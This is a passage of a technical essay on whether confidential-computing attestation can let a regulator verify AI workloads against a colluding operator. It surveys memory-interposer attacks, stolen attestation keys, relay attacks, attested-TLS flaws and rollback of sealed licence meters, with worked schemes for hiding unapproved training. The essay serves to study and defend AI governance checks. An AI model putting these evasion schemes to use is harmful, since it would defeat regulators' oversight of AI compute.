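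The tenant's claim that "this rack only runs inference" is about what the program can't do, which is harder to review than what it does. A serving program might include a function for fine-tuning (further training on new data) that is switched off by default. The hash would be correct and the description of normal use would be true, but the claim would become false as soon as somebody switched the function on. The review also can't reveal much about the model itself, because nobody can tell how a model will respond to every prompt by inspecting the billions of numbers that make it up.

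Even careful software can fail if its reviewers assumed too much about the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside an SEV-SNP CVM. The code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time reveals nothing about the key. A reviewer would have approved this standard defence, but the keys leaked through the encrypted contents of memory.

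### Why encrypted memory still leaves a gap

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, and data travel between them over wires on the motherboard. An operator with physical access can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. To defend against this completely, the processor would have to prevent anyone from reading the data (confidentiality), detect altered data (integrity), and detect old data put in place of new (freshness).

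Current server TEEs encrypt memory, but the encryption is deterministic. In simplified form, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, P)

where P is a block of data, a is its physical address, K is the encryption key and C is the ciphertext that goes to memory. As Sakurai explains, the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same.

Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 to the same address under deterministic memory encryption. Someone watching the wires sees three ciphertexts, and the first and third are identical. The watcher can't decrypt them but knows that the old value has returned. If a program writes only a few possible values to an address, such repetitions can reveal the values. Wilke demonstrates leaks of this kind in a doctoral thesis on deterministic memory encryption.

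Now suppose the write of 1 never reaches the memory module. The ciphertext for 0 is still there, and the processor later decrypts it without error. The attacker has made the CVM continue with an out-of-date value without learning anything.

Both problems would be solved if the processor also fed a count of the writes so far into the encryption, because repeated values would encrypt differently and an old ciphertext would no longer decrypt properly. But the processor then has to protect the counters, and there are far too many to fit on the chip. The known solution is to store them in ordinary memory, hash them together in a tree and keep only the top of the tree on the chip. The processor has to check a path through this tree when it reads data, which uses memory bandwidth. An integrity code of 8 bytes for every 64-byte block would also take up 125 GB on a machine with a terabyte of memory,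 not including the tree.

Intel's original SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues describe the server design as a step back, taken to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large AI models could not run in 512 MB, so the vendors had a good reason for the change, but it removed the protection that a verifier needs against the data center's owner.

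### Four attacks on the memory bus

Researchers published four practical attacks on this weakness between September 2025 and September 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Guarantee that failed | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | physical, with a device that listens | about $1,000 | confidentiality, including SGX attestation keys | SGX on third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory |
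| Battering RAM (2025) | physical, with a device that interferes | under $50 | confidentiality and integrity, including SEV-SNP launch measurements | server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | physical, with a device that listens, plus control of the host's software | under $1,000 | confidentiality, including TDX and SGX attestation keys | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and SEV-SNP on Zen 5, all with DDR5 |
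| DDRop (2026) | one brief physical visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | freshness, including TDX launch measurements | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

The cost figures for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. On 22 October 2025, Keysight noted that neither attack directly applied to the newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Intel announced that the group behind WireTap had extended its work to DDR5.

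Chuang and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that projects relying on TEEs had used this supposed expense to play down the danger. Their own setup used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The $159 figure for DDRop (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) covers parts when building ten at a time and excludes research and assembly. The DDRop researchers have published their designs, so a later attacker would not have to repeat the research. A company that can afford a rack of GPUs can also afford any of these sums.

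Attacks are also getting harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 attack equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an alert observer might have spotted. DDRop is a compact board that works at the memory's full speed. Someone can install it in minutes and do everything else in software. KU Leuven (2025), the university of several of the researchers, says that Battering RAM can leave no trace and that data centre maintenance staff are among those who could carry it out.

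According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it. The researchers put another customer's CVM into debug mode and copied its memory. They also gave their own CVM the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the TDX module then reported the false measurement as true. DDRop had more limited effects on AMD machines, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

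The false measurement is worse for the regulator, because it lets a colluding tenant and operator start a CVM with an unapproved model and present that model as the approved one.

### What one stolen key allows

TEE.fail caused a different kind of damage, because the secret it extracted is useful on other machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies a server's attestation key, from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", meaning fully patched. They could then create their own attestation keys, sign those keys with the PCK, and use them to sign any report on any computer.

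In the earlier example with the nonce 7c1e, an impostor program with a stolen PCK could fool the regulator from a server with no TEE in use. The impostor creates a key pair and writes a quote with the register values that the regulator expects, a4f0, 1b22, c9d7 and 58ee. No CVM produced these values, but they are not secret, so the impostor can simply copy them. The nonce is correct because the regulator has just sent it. The signature is valid, and the certificate chain leads to Intel's genuine root. Nobody has reported the PCK stolen, so the revocation check passes. The regulator then encrypts the key for the approved weights with the impostor's public key and sends it to the impostor.

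The GPU's report does not prevent this, even though the thief has no NVIDIA key. A genuine GPU in another computer can produce a genuine report that contains 7c1e, and the impostor can include that report's hash in the false quote. Only the reviewed agent ties the GPU to a particular CVM, and a false quote is no evidence that the agent is running, so the GPU's report shows only that a healthy confidential GPU exists somewhere.

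Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a notebook tool for programmers and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running without TEE protection. Genuine reports can mislead a verifier even when nobody has stolen a key, as described in the discussion of relayed attestation.

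A stolen key also widens the assumption about tampering. Under the ordinary rules for accepting quotes, the regulator must assume that nobody has touched its rack and that nobody has extracted a key from any Intel server whose certificate it would accept, including one that the operator bought second-hand and took apart in a workshop. The regulator can narrow this assumption by accepting only particular processors that it knows to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, or proof that the machine is in a trusted provider's facility, and say that several projects are introducing these measures.

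DDRop, by contrast, leaves the signing key in the processor and requires an interposer in the machine that answers the attestation request. A list of approved processors would not help if the operator had installed the interposer in a machine with one of those processors.

### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD accept the results but say that such attacks fall outside what they promise their products will resist. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel referred to its own 2021 paper, which states that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical capabilities. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newer attack does not change this position.

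AMD likewise treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP, and says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not mitigating a method that required access to the motherboard. SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

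The vendors have a fair case, since they published these limits before the attacks appeared. Chuang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to applications that use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues are more critical of the vendors, arguing that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the racks.

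The regulator does not need to settle who is right, because its adversary is the operator, and both vendors have said in writing that they do not promise security against an operator who attaches equipment to the machine. The regulator should not treat an attestation quote from either vendor's processor as evidence of more security than the vendor claims.

Vendors sometimes repair flaws they regard as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack on the Secure Processor that requires physical access. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but released firmware updates as an extra layer of defence. It could do so because the flaw was in code it could replace. The memory encryption engine, however, is part of the silicon, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update can change it on current processors.

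### What revocation and new memory protection can repair

Revocation works well when the vendor knows what has gone wrong and can supply a fix or replacement. Intel can revoke the certificate of a PCK it knows was stolen, and verifiers can refuse older firmware once AMD has fixed a flaw such as Fabricked. Refusing older firmware assumes that a machine running it can't produce the signature of an updated machine. The leaked seed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* is so damaging because it breaks that assumption.

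Revocation helps less against the interposer attacks, because a copied key keeps working normally in its original machine and the theft may never be discovered. Each server has its own PCK, so verifiers can check whether quotes from different servers trace back to the same key. If the regulator's rack has nine servers but all the quotes lead to one key, something is wrong. An operator who extracts nine keys can still pass this check.

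Intel could in principle revoke the certificates of every affected processor. That would shut out honest customers on several generations of Xeon, and new certificates for the same machines would certify keys that are just as easy to extract. Raising the minimum firmware version would not help either, since no version fixes the problem. In a DDRop attack, a genuine processor signs a false measurement without any key being stolen, so nobody has grounds to revoke its certificate until someone finds the interposer.

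Revoking a key also doesn't undo earlier harm. If the regulator learns in June that a key leaked at some unknown earlier date, it has to doubt every quote that relied on the key, including those it has already accepted. If it unlocked model weights for an impostor in March, it cannot take them back.

Intel already offers a stronger form of memory protection, a cryptographic integrity mode that stores a check value with the data, and suggests it as additional protection against interposers. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would prevent an attacker from tampering with a CVM that uses a different encryption key, which rules out the DDRop attack on another customer's debug setting. However, an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own CVM. The mode therefore helps a tenant who distrusts the operator, but does little for a regulator who distrusts both the operator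 and the tenant. It also would not stop a device that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail, because it only checks for altered data.

Memory encryption with full freshness would stop writes from disappearing unnoticed, and if the ciphertext changed with every write, it would also end the leaks from repeated values. It would need new processors, and as of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic, partly because performance reasons led Intel to give up the older design that had this protection.

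Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and add trusted connections to devices, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation, but gives no dates. TDX quotes currently depend on two SGX enclaves, so Intel will presumably have to rebuild that part of the signing process. It could protect the keys better when it does, but has not said it will.

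AMD is adding tamper sensors to some chips, but not to its server processors. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, certain Versal chips, used in defence and networking equipment, will carry a second die that detects attacks through the back of the silicon and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the die. Samples are due in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. This type of sensor guards the chip, but an interposer sits outside it, between the chip and the memory.

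Better memory protection would help only new machines. A rack installed in 2026 will keep the same memory encryption for as long as it runs, and no software update will enable the regulator to detect whether someone has attached a device to it.

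## Relayed and proxied attestation

A chip's signed quote reaches the regulator through the operator's equipment, which carries every message, and another company may check or repackage the evidence on the way. In proxied attestation, another party or device passes on, translates or vouches for the evidence. Much of this is honest and convenient, but in a relay attack, someone presents genuine evidence from one machine as if it described another. Because every signature in a relay attack is real, the operator may not need a stolen key, as the impostor in the last section did.

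### Whose word the regulator takes

Checking a quote takes specialised code, so some customers leave it to a verifier service, which issues its own signed token with the result. Customers of Microsoft Azure Attestation, for example, verify Microsoft's signature on a statement that the TEE is running properly in Microsoft's cloud, according to *TEE engineering Part 1*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots. The service is proprietary, so they have to trust that Microsoft's statement is true.

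An ordinary customer may gain from this arrangement, since a machine in Microsoft's data centre is less likely to contain an interposer than one on a stranger's premises. The regulator can't rely on this, because its adversary is the operator. If the rack is in Azure, Microsoft both runs the machines and signs the token. The regulator should also ask for the original quote and check it against Intel's root.

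Even the original quote can depend on the operator's software. When the post appeared, Azure's TDX machines first started a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft's software inside the CVM that supplied a vTPM. The quote covered the paravisor, and the vTPM covered the customer's system. Outsiders had no source code to compare with the paravisor's measurement, so they had to trust Microsoft for everything above the paravisor. Microsoft has since released an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*).

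The regulator already relies on NVIDIA for the GPU's certificate and the correct firmware values, so accepting a GPU token from NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service doesn't require trusting another company. But it does require trusting the online service and its signing key, and anyone who controlled them could approve any GPU. If the token also covers the processor, the regulator is relying on NVIDIA to verify Intel's or AMD's chip.

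In another kind of proxied attestation, a TEE vouches for a device attached to it. The agent in the earlier worked example did this when it hashed the GPU's report into the processor's quote. The regulator then relies on Intel, NVIDIA and whoever reviewed the agent. The agent's software must also be securely bound to the thing it vouches for. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a failure to do this in Constellation, a system for running clusters of CVMs. Constellation tied a new machine's public key to its TPM, but not to the TPM's record of the software running there. An insider at the cloud provider could have used this to add their own machine to a customer's cluster. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.5.2.

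A dishonest host can also pass off another machine's evidence as its own. Intel's certificate and the measurement are then both accurate, but they describe a different machine. The regulator has only the operator's assurance that the machine in the rack is the one that signed the evidence.

### One exchange with two machines

Suppose machine A is an honest TDX server running the approved model, and machine B trains an unapproved one. To check slot 7 of the rack, the regulator sends the nonce 5d20 to that slot's network address.

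In one scenario, A is in slot 7. Its agent creates a key pair, puts a hash of the nonce and the public key in report_data, and returns the quote. In the other, B is in slot 7 and A is in another building. B forwards the nonce to A and sends A's reply back unchanged. B then keeps forwarding messages, so the regulator and A exchange encrypted messages through B. The values below are invented.

| What the regulator observes | A in slot 7 | B in slot 7, forwarding to A |
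|---|---|---|
| Nonce behind the report data | 5d20 | 5d20 |
| Certificate chain | valid, to Intel's root | valid, to Intel's root |
| Registers | approved values | approved values |
| Hash of the public key | 61ee | 61ee |
| Answer to an encrypted test prompt | the approved model's | the approved model's |
| Time until the quote arrives | 212 ms | 214 ms |

Only the time differs, and ordinary network delays vary by more than two milliseconds. The regulator would accept the evidence in both worlds, although slot 7 does what the tenant claims in only one of them. A later section formalizes this as an indistinguishability argument.

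The nonce showed that A signed after the regulator chose 5d20. But the regulator sent the number to a network address, and anyone who received it could pass it on. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays correspondence chess against two grandmasters and sends each one's moves to the other. She either wins one game or draws both without knowing how to play. Every move she sends is fresh, but the other grandmaster chose it.

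Designers who want both freshness and binding to a particular attester have to specify them separately. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) lists them as two requirements and checks its protocol against each.

A can't warn the verifier either, because an honest chip in its position can't distinguish a relayed request from a direct one (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020). Their paper, *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, describes the problem as the difference between "some" root of trust and "the" root of trust in a specific device, where a root of trust is the minimal component on which the rest of the machine's security depends. Attestation easily shows that some genuine chip answered. In the example, the claims about genuineness, code and freshness are all true of A, but none of them need be true of B, which might not even contain a TEE.

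### The cuckoo attack

Parno described this problem in 2008, before confidential AI, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. In his example, a user named Alice has a computer, C, that contains a TPM and may be infected with malware. An attacker owns another machine, M, with its own TPM. Malware on C forwards Alice's requests to M and returns the answers, so Alice believes that M's TPM is inside her computer. Parno called this a cuckoo attack.

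Parno wrote the situation as a small set of logical rules. A TPM deserves trust if it is inside a physically secure computer, and not otherwise. A computer deserves trust if the TPM inside it does. One further rule reflects how people used TPMs in practice:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, if computer c reports that TPM t is inside it, then t is inside it. The malware makes C report M's TPM. By the rule, that TPM is inside C, which Alice knows to be physically secure, so both the TPM and C deserve trust. But the same TPM is also inside M, which is not secure, so neither the TPM nor C deserves trust. The rules contradict each other, and Parno blamed the rule above.

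He proposed two replacements. One relies on a hardwired connection to the TPM. The other relies on a person:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

If a trusted person p states that t is inside c, then it is. Relying on such a statement is close to physical attestation. Alice could vouch for her own computer's integrity, but a regulator facing an operator who can physically attack the hardware has no trusted person to vouch for it until the regulator sends one.

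### Attested TLS and the 2026 findings

In the A-and-B exchange, B could relay messages but not read them. Recent work on attested TLS concerns the danger that a relay could also read them.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. During its opening handshake, the client and server each send half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, from which both compute a secret that an eavesdropper can't. The server then signs the handshake with a private key to show who it is. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client also learns what software the server runs. In intra-handshake attestation, the server produces the quote during the handshake.

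*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studied designs that send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client learns which software the server is running, but loses the certificate's assurance about which server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server with acceptable evidence.

Sardar then studied relay attacks with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming that the cryptography is unbreakable and the attacker controls the network. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model in which the diversion attack is already fixed, so anything ProVerif finds is a separate problem. In this model, the server has the TEE and the client checks the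 evidence. The attacker can also obtain the private key that the server created for the connection.

They wanted to know whether accepted evidence belongs to the session in which the client accepts it. For every piece of evidence, if the client accepts it in a session with secret x, and the server produced it in a session with secret y, then x should equal y. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, define three levels of this property:

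- Level 1 uses the shared Diffie-Hellman secret.
- Level 2 uses the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake.
- Level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards.

Each level implies the ones before it. Level 3 matters most to a client with a secret to send, because the level 3 key protects the secret.

They tested seven values that a server might put in report_data. The early exporter in the table is a value both sides derive from the client's opening message.

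| Binding | Used by |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, originally |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce | no product listed |
| 3. The early exporter | no product listed |
| 4. The server's public key | no product listed |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | no product listed |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code, and Meta's updated specification |
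| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | a draft internet standard |

Sardar (2026) reported to the engineers who maintain TLS, in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that none of the seven reached even level 1. If the quote includes only a nonce, B can open its own session with A, pass on the client's nonce, and present A's quote in the session between B and the client, all without stealing anything. Including the server's public key in the quote prevents this as long as the private key stays inside A. If B has obtained the private key, B can itself complete the handshake with the client and read everything that follows.

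The regulator's earlier worked example has the same weakness, because its quote covered a nonce, a public key and the GPU's report. An operator with the CVM's private key could have decrypted the key to the model's weights.

How much the result matters therefore depends on how likely the private key is to leak. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who develop the confidential computing platform Cocos AI, accept in *TLS and TEEs* that their evidence isn't tied to the TLS session. But they say that an attacker must first extract the key from the TEE, and that their protocol is secure if the key stays there. They also concede that a careful design shouldn't depend on that one assumption.

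This defence is reasonable against a software-level operator with no other flaw to use, but weak against a physical-level operator, given that the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from a CVM's encrypted memory with cheap equipment. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) mentions that keys can also leak through bugs in the server's code or when somebody outside the CVM supplies them. A key may also be guessable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success. A quote would not reveal that a key had leaked or was guessable.

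*CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the public entry for CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel machines and rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. The consortium archived its demonstration code in July, and the draft standard was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory that month. Privasys, another vendor, replaced its intra-handshake code in early September.

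Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable. Their document is a working draft without formal approval, although a conference accepted the underlying paper. They also compare the 7.5 rating with the 5.9 for Fabricked to argue that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. I would put little weight on that comparison because different organisations assigned the scores and the physical attacks in the list often have no score.

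Trail of Bits had already audited Meta's system, without using formal methods, and had not found the relay attack. Formal methods also have limits. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar recommended intra-handshake attestation as fast and, based on formal verification, highly secure. The later work covered a property that the earlier analysis had not, and the recommendation no longer held.

Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, suggested a deeper failure. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly objects that the researchers broke one way of using evidence and left the hardware and signatures intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells alternative software that attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and then uses the secret to set up the connection. He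 claims that this makes diversion to another location impossible. It shuts out machines that can't attest, but a genuine TEE in the wrong building can still attest and would receive the secret.

### Binding the session to the quote

One remedy is to make the evidence depend on the session's secrets. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet propose changing the message in which the server signs the handshake, which would achieve level 2. They doubt that any intra-handshake design can reach level 3, because the key that protects the client's data depends on handshake messages that the server sends after it produces the evidence.

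Post-handshake attestation takes place after that key exists. Both sides derive a value from the finished session, and the server puts it in report_data. If B runs one session with the regulator and another with A, the two values differ and the regulator rejects the quote. In April 2026, Sardar listed no known attacks on this approach, though he also co-wrote the draft standard for it.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange came from inside the CVM and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Existing applications and TLS libraries do not need to change.

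Session binding restores three of the seven claims for whichever machine can read the conversation: it is genuine, it runs the stated code, and its evidence is fresh. Post-handshake attestation adds modest overhead, since it needs new software above TLS and at least one more exchange of messages, and the client has to hold back its secrets until that exchange finishes. An operator who can read all of A's memory could still copy the session's keys.

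None of this helps with slot 7. When B forwards the encrypted traffic unopened, the only session is between the regulator and A, so the values match. The regulator's secrets are safe, but B is still training the unapproved model.

### Known device identities

Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors as a defense against stolen keys, and the list could also help against relays. On Intel machines, it would contain each processor's Protected Platform Identifier (PPID), which a verifier can link to that processor's quotes. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues suggest that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their machines. That works for a customer who trusts the provider, but a regulator would need someone else to compile the list, because a dishonest operator could add a machine from its own workshop.

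This remedy again supports the claim that the device is the same one as before. B can answer through A only if A is on the list, and the regulator can make this expensive by requiring a different identifier from every slot. CVMs on one processor share a PPID, so an operator with nine slots would need nine listed machines running approved software somewhere. B would then have to be a tenth machine, and the regulator would still have no evidence that nothing else is running.

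A list of machines also doesn't show who has custody of them, because a listed machine keeps its identifier when somebody moves it. The list doesn't help either if the operator has stolen a listed machine's key. If the identifier and the software measurement arrive in separate reports, the operator may also be able to combine reports from different machines, as a later section discusses.

Keeping the list correct takes most of the effort. Someone has to match each identifier to a machine at the start and record every replaced processor. If the operator moves a running CVM to another server, the CVM will also show a new PPID, so the operator has to announce such moves or the regulator has to attest again.

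### Response-time limits

B's detour to A takes time, which a verifier can try to measure. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal called presence attestation, which first uses ordinary remote attestation to check that a genuine chip exists, then checks, for example by timing, that the chip is inside the device in question.

Brands and Chaum introduced the underlying technique, distance bounding, in the 1990s. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) explains that the verifier sends a series of challenges and times each response. If the device needs at most t seconds to respond and may be at most d metres away, the verifier should reject any response that takes longer than

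t + 2d/c

where c is the speed of light. For a car key, both terms can be tiny. For a signed quote, t is far too large and variable. Parno noted that TPMs of his day took half a second or more to identify themselves, while light could circle the earth about four times. Even if a modern chip's signing time varied by only one millisecond, that would be enough to hide a relay to a machine 150 kilometres away.

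Faster hardware would narrow the gap but could not close it. A machine ten metres away adds about 67 nanoseconds to the round trip, so a relay to the next row of racks would be very hard to detect. Parno's more basic objection is that an attacker who has extracted a chip's key can give it to the machine under test, which then answers immediately without a relay. A physical-level operator with a stolen PCK could do this today.

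The Flashbots post suggests having the TEE do the timing. A program in the TEE would contact the cloud provider's website and use the processor's cycle counter to show that the reply came from the same data centre. This relies on the provider to keep its website's private key in its own buildings. If the provider is the adversary, it can put a copy of that key anywhere.

At best, then, timing shows that a chip with the right key is within some distance of the clock, which restores part of the custody claim. The regulator would have to pay for a trusted clock near the rack and for chips that can answer within a few nanoseconds of a predictable time.

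### A direct physical channel

An engineer could visit the rack and plug a device into the server in slot 7. This keeps other machines from answering the engineer directly, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues show that software on the server, which controls the port, can still forward the engineer's messages to another machine over a different connection.

Even if the chip only answers requests that arrive through its own cable port, the operator can station an accomplice beside A with a second device that plugs into A and repeats the engineer's messages. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues conclude that a machine can repeat any challenge that another machine can send. They use a fingerprint as the challenge instead, because the same person can't touch sensors in two buildings at once. Phones and laptops have suitable sensors connected to their TEEs, but a fingerprint sensor would be an odd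 addition to a GPU server.

Parno's preferred hardware solution was a special port wired directly to the security chip. In slot 7, such a port would lead to B's own chip, if B had one, and B's software could not redirect the messages. If nobody had rewired the port, this would restore sameness, as well as custody at the time of the visit. Manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector, and someone would have to visit every machine.

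The engineer would not have to return for every check, because they could record the chip's identifier on the first visit and the regulator could look for it in later quotes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues warn that this record is useful only as long as the identity it refers to lasts. If the chip uses short-lived keys that can't be traced to a particular device, somebody has to identify the chip again for every session.

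## What a cloud operator gains by resetting a TEE

A software-level operator can give an Intel server a new identity from a menu in its BIOS, the firmware that starts it. The server's identifier can therefore change even if nobody has moved or opened the machine. The operator can also restart the server, restore an older copy of its disk, or run two copies of the same CVM. Operators often have legitimate reasons to do these things.

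"TEE reset" also has no settled meaning. Here it means any operator action that returns a TEE, its stored state or its registered identity to an earlier or blank condition. The table below includes replacing the workload after attestation because the operator usually has to shut down the attested CVM to do it, and can restart that CVM before the next check.

| Action | Claim that fails | What a later quote reveals |
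|---|---|---|
| Restarting the TEE so that its memory is lost | stored state not rewound, if the software kept it only in memory | a new public key, which a crash would also produce |
| Restoring an older sealed state | stored state not rewound | nothing |
| Running two copies from one state | stored state not rewound, and nothing else running | nothing about the other copy |
| Re-registering the platform | same device as before, which the regulator can no longer check | an unfamiliar identifier |
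| Attesting, then replacing the workload | stated code, from the moment of replacement | nothing, if the approved workload is back |

### Restarting

When a CVM stops, it loses everything in its private memory, including its keys and any unsaved records. When it starts again, the same software produces the same register values, so the new quote contains the same measurements as the old one. However, the agent creates a new key pair, so a regulator that kept the old public key can tell that the CVM has restarted, but not whether the operator restarted it on purpose.

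Many TEE restarts do no harm. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), a study of 29 designs that combine TEEs with blockchains, calls a program in a TEE stateless if its output depends only on its current input. A server that answers prompts with fixed weights and keeps no log is nearly stateless, so its operator has no history to erase and gains nothing from a restart.

The exception is a program whose output varies from run to run. Wilde and colleagues point out that an operator can run such a program several times and keep the result it prefers. Suppose the regulator requires a safety test inside the TEE, and an unsafe model passes one time in ten by luck. The operator can restart the test until the model passes, then submit a genuine quote for that run. Preventing this requires a counter of attempts that persists across restarts.

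### Restoring an older sealed state

A program that needs to keep state across restarts has to save it to a disk, which the operator controls. TEEs such as SGX offer sealed storage to protect this state. The processor derives a sealing key from its own secret and the program's measurement, and the program encrypts its state with that key. The operator cannot read the encrypted file, and the encryption adds a check value so that decryption fails if anyone has changed it. Neither a different program nor the same program on another machine can decrypt the file.

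Last week's file passes the same check as today's, because the program encrypted both with the same key and nobody has altered either. The check value shows only that the program once wrote the file, and writing a newer file doesn't change the old one. Sealed storage therefore protects a file's secrecy and integrity but doesn't guarantee that the file is the latest version. A CVM that gets its disk key from the regulator's key server has the same problem, because that key also decrypts every earlier version of the disk.

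Wilde and colleagues describe the attack with a program that starts in state s<sub>0</sub> and updates its state with a function f. If it receives the inputs i<sub>1</sub> and i<sub>2</sub>, it should move through

s<sub>1</sub> = f(s<sub>0</sub>, i<sub>1</sub>) and s<sub>2</sub> = f(s<sub>1</sub>, i<sub>2</sub>)

The operator stops the program after it has sealed s<sub>1</sub>, gives it the file for s<sub>0</sub> when it restarts, and then sends i<sub>2</sub>. The program computes f(s<sub>0</sub>, i<sub>2</sub>), and i<sub>1</sub> has disappeared from its history. This is a rollback attack, and also a kind of forking attack, because the program's history now has two branches.

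Offline licensing shows what an operator could gain from a rollback. Under this scheme, an AI chip works only while it has a licence with unused allowance. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a sample licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, about a week's use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie warns that signing the record of used licences would prevent simple edits but would not stop the owner from loading an old record back into memory.

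Suppose a regulator licenses one GPU for 1,000 GPU-hours. A metering program in the CVM counts the hours and seals the total on the server's disk, and the GPU cannot run without this program. On the first day, the operator copies the sealed file, which records 0 hours. It runs the GPU for 990 hours, stops the CVM, restores the copy and starts again. In a year of 8,760 hours, the operator can complete eight of these cycles and run 840 hours of a ninth. At the end of the year, the program reports 840 hours in a quote with valid signatures and approved measurements, although the GPU has run for more than ten times as long.

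A regulator that took monthly readings would catch this operator, because the total would fall from 744 hours at the end of January to 426 at the end of February. A more careful operator would copy the file at 80 hours, keep running until the end of January, and restore that copy just before the reading. If it made each reading 80 hours higher than the last, the year would end at 960 hours and the total would never fall, so the regulator's records of past readings would not reveal the rollbacks. Towards December, the operator would have to restore the file more often, because less of the allowance would remain.

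### Running two copies from one state

The operator can also leave the first program running and start a second copy from the same file. On SGX, two copies of one program on the same machine have the same measurement and sealing key, and Wilde and colleagues note that the hardware offers no way to tell them apart. They studied only SGX but expect other TEEs to have similar limitations.

On a server with eight GPUs, the operator could start eight CVMs from the file that records 0 hours and give each its own GPU. Unless the licence names one particular GPU, each CVM would correctly count to 1,000, and the operator would get 8,000 GPU-hours from one licence without restoring anything.

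Protection against rollback doesn't necessarily prevent copying. Wilde and colleagues found copying attacks on three blockchain platforms in production. On Phala, an operator could run two copies of a program under the same address and choose which one answered a request, so a client could receive an out-of-date answer without knowing it. A similar attack worked on the Secret Network despite rollback defences that other researchers had proposed. On Ten, which chooses a machine at random to submit the next batch of transactions, an operator could start extra copies to improve its chances. The Phala attack is the closest parallel to the regulator's rack, where one copy with a clean log could answer the regulator while another did the work.

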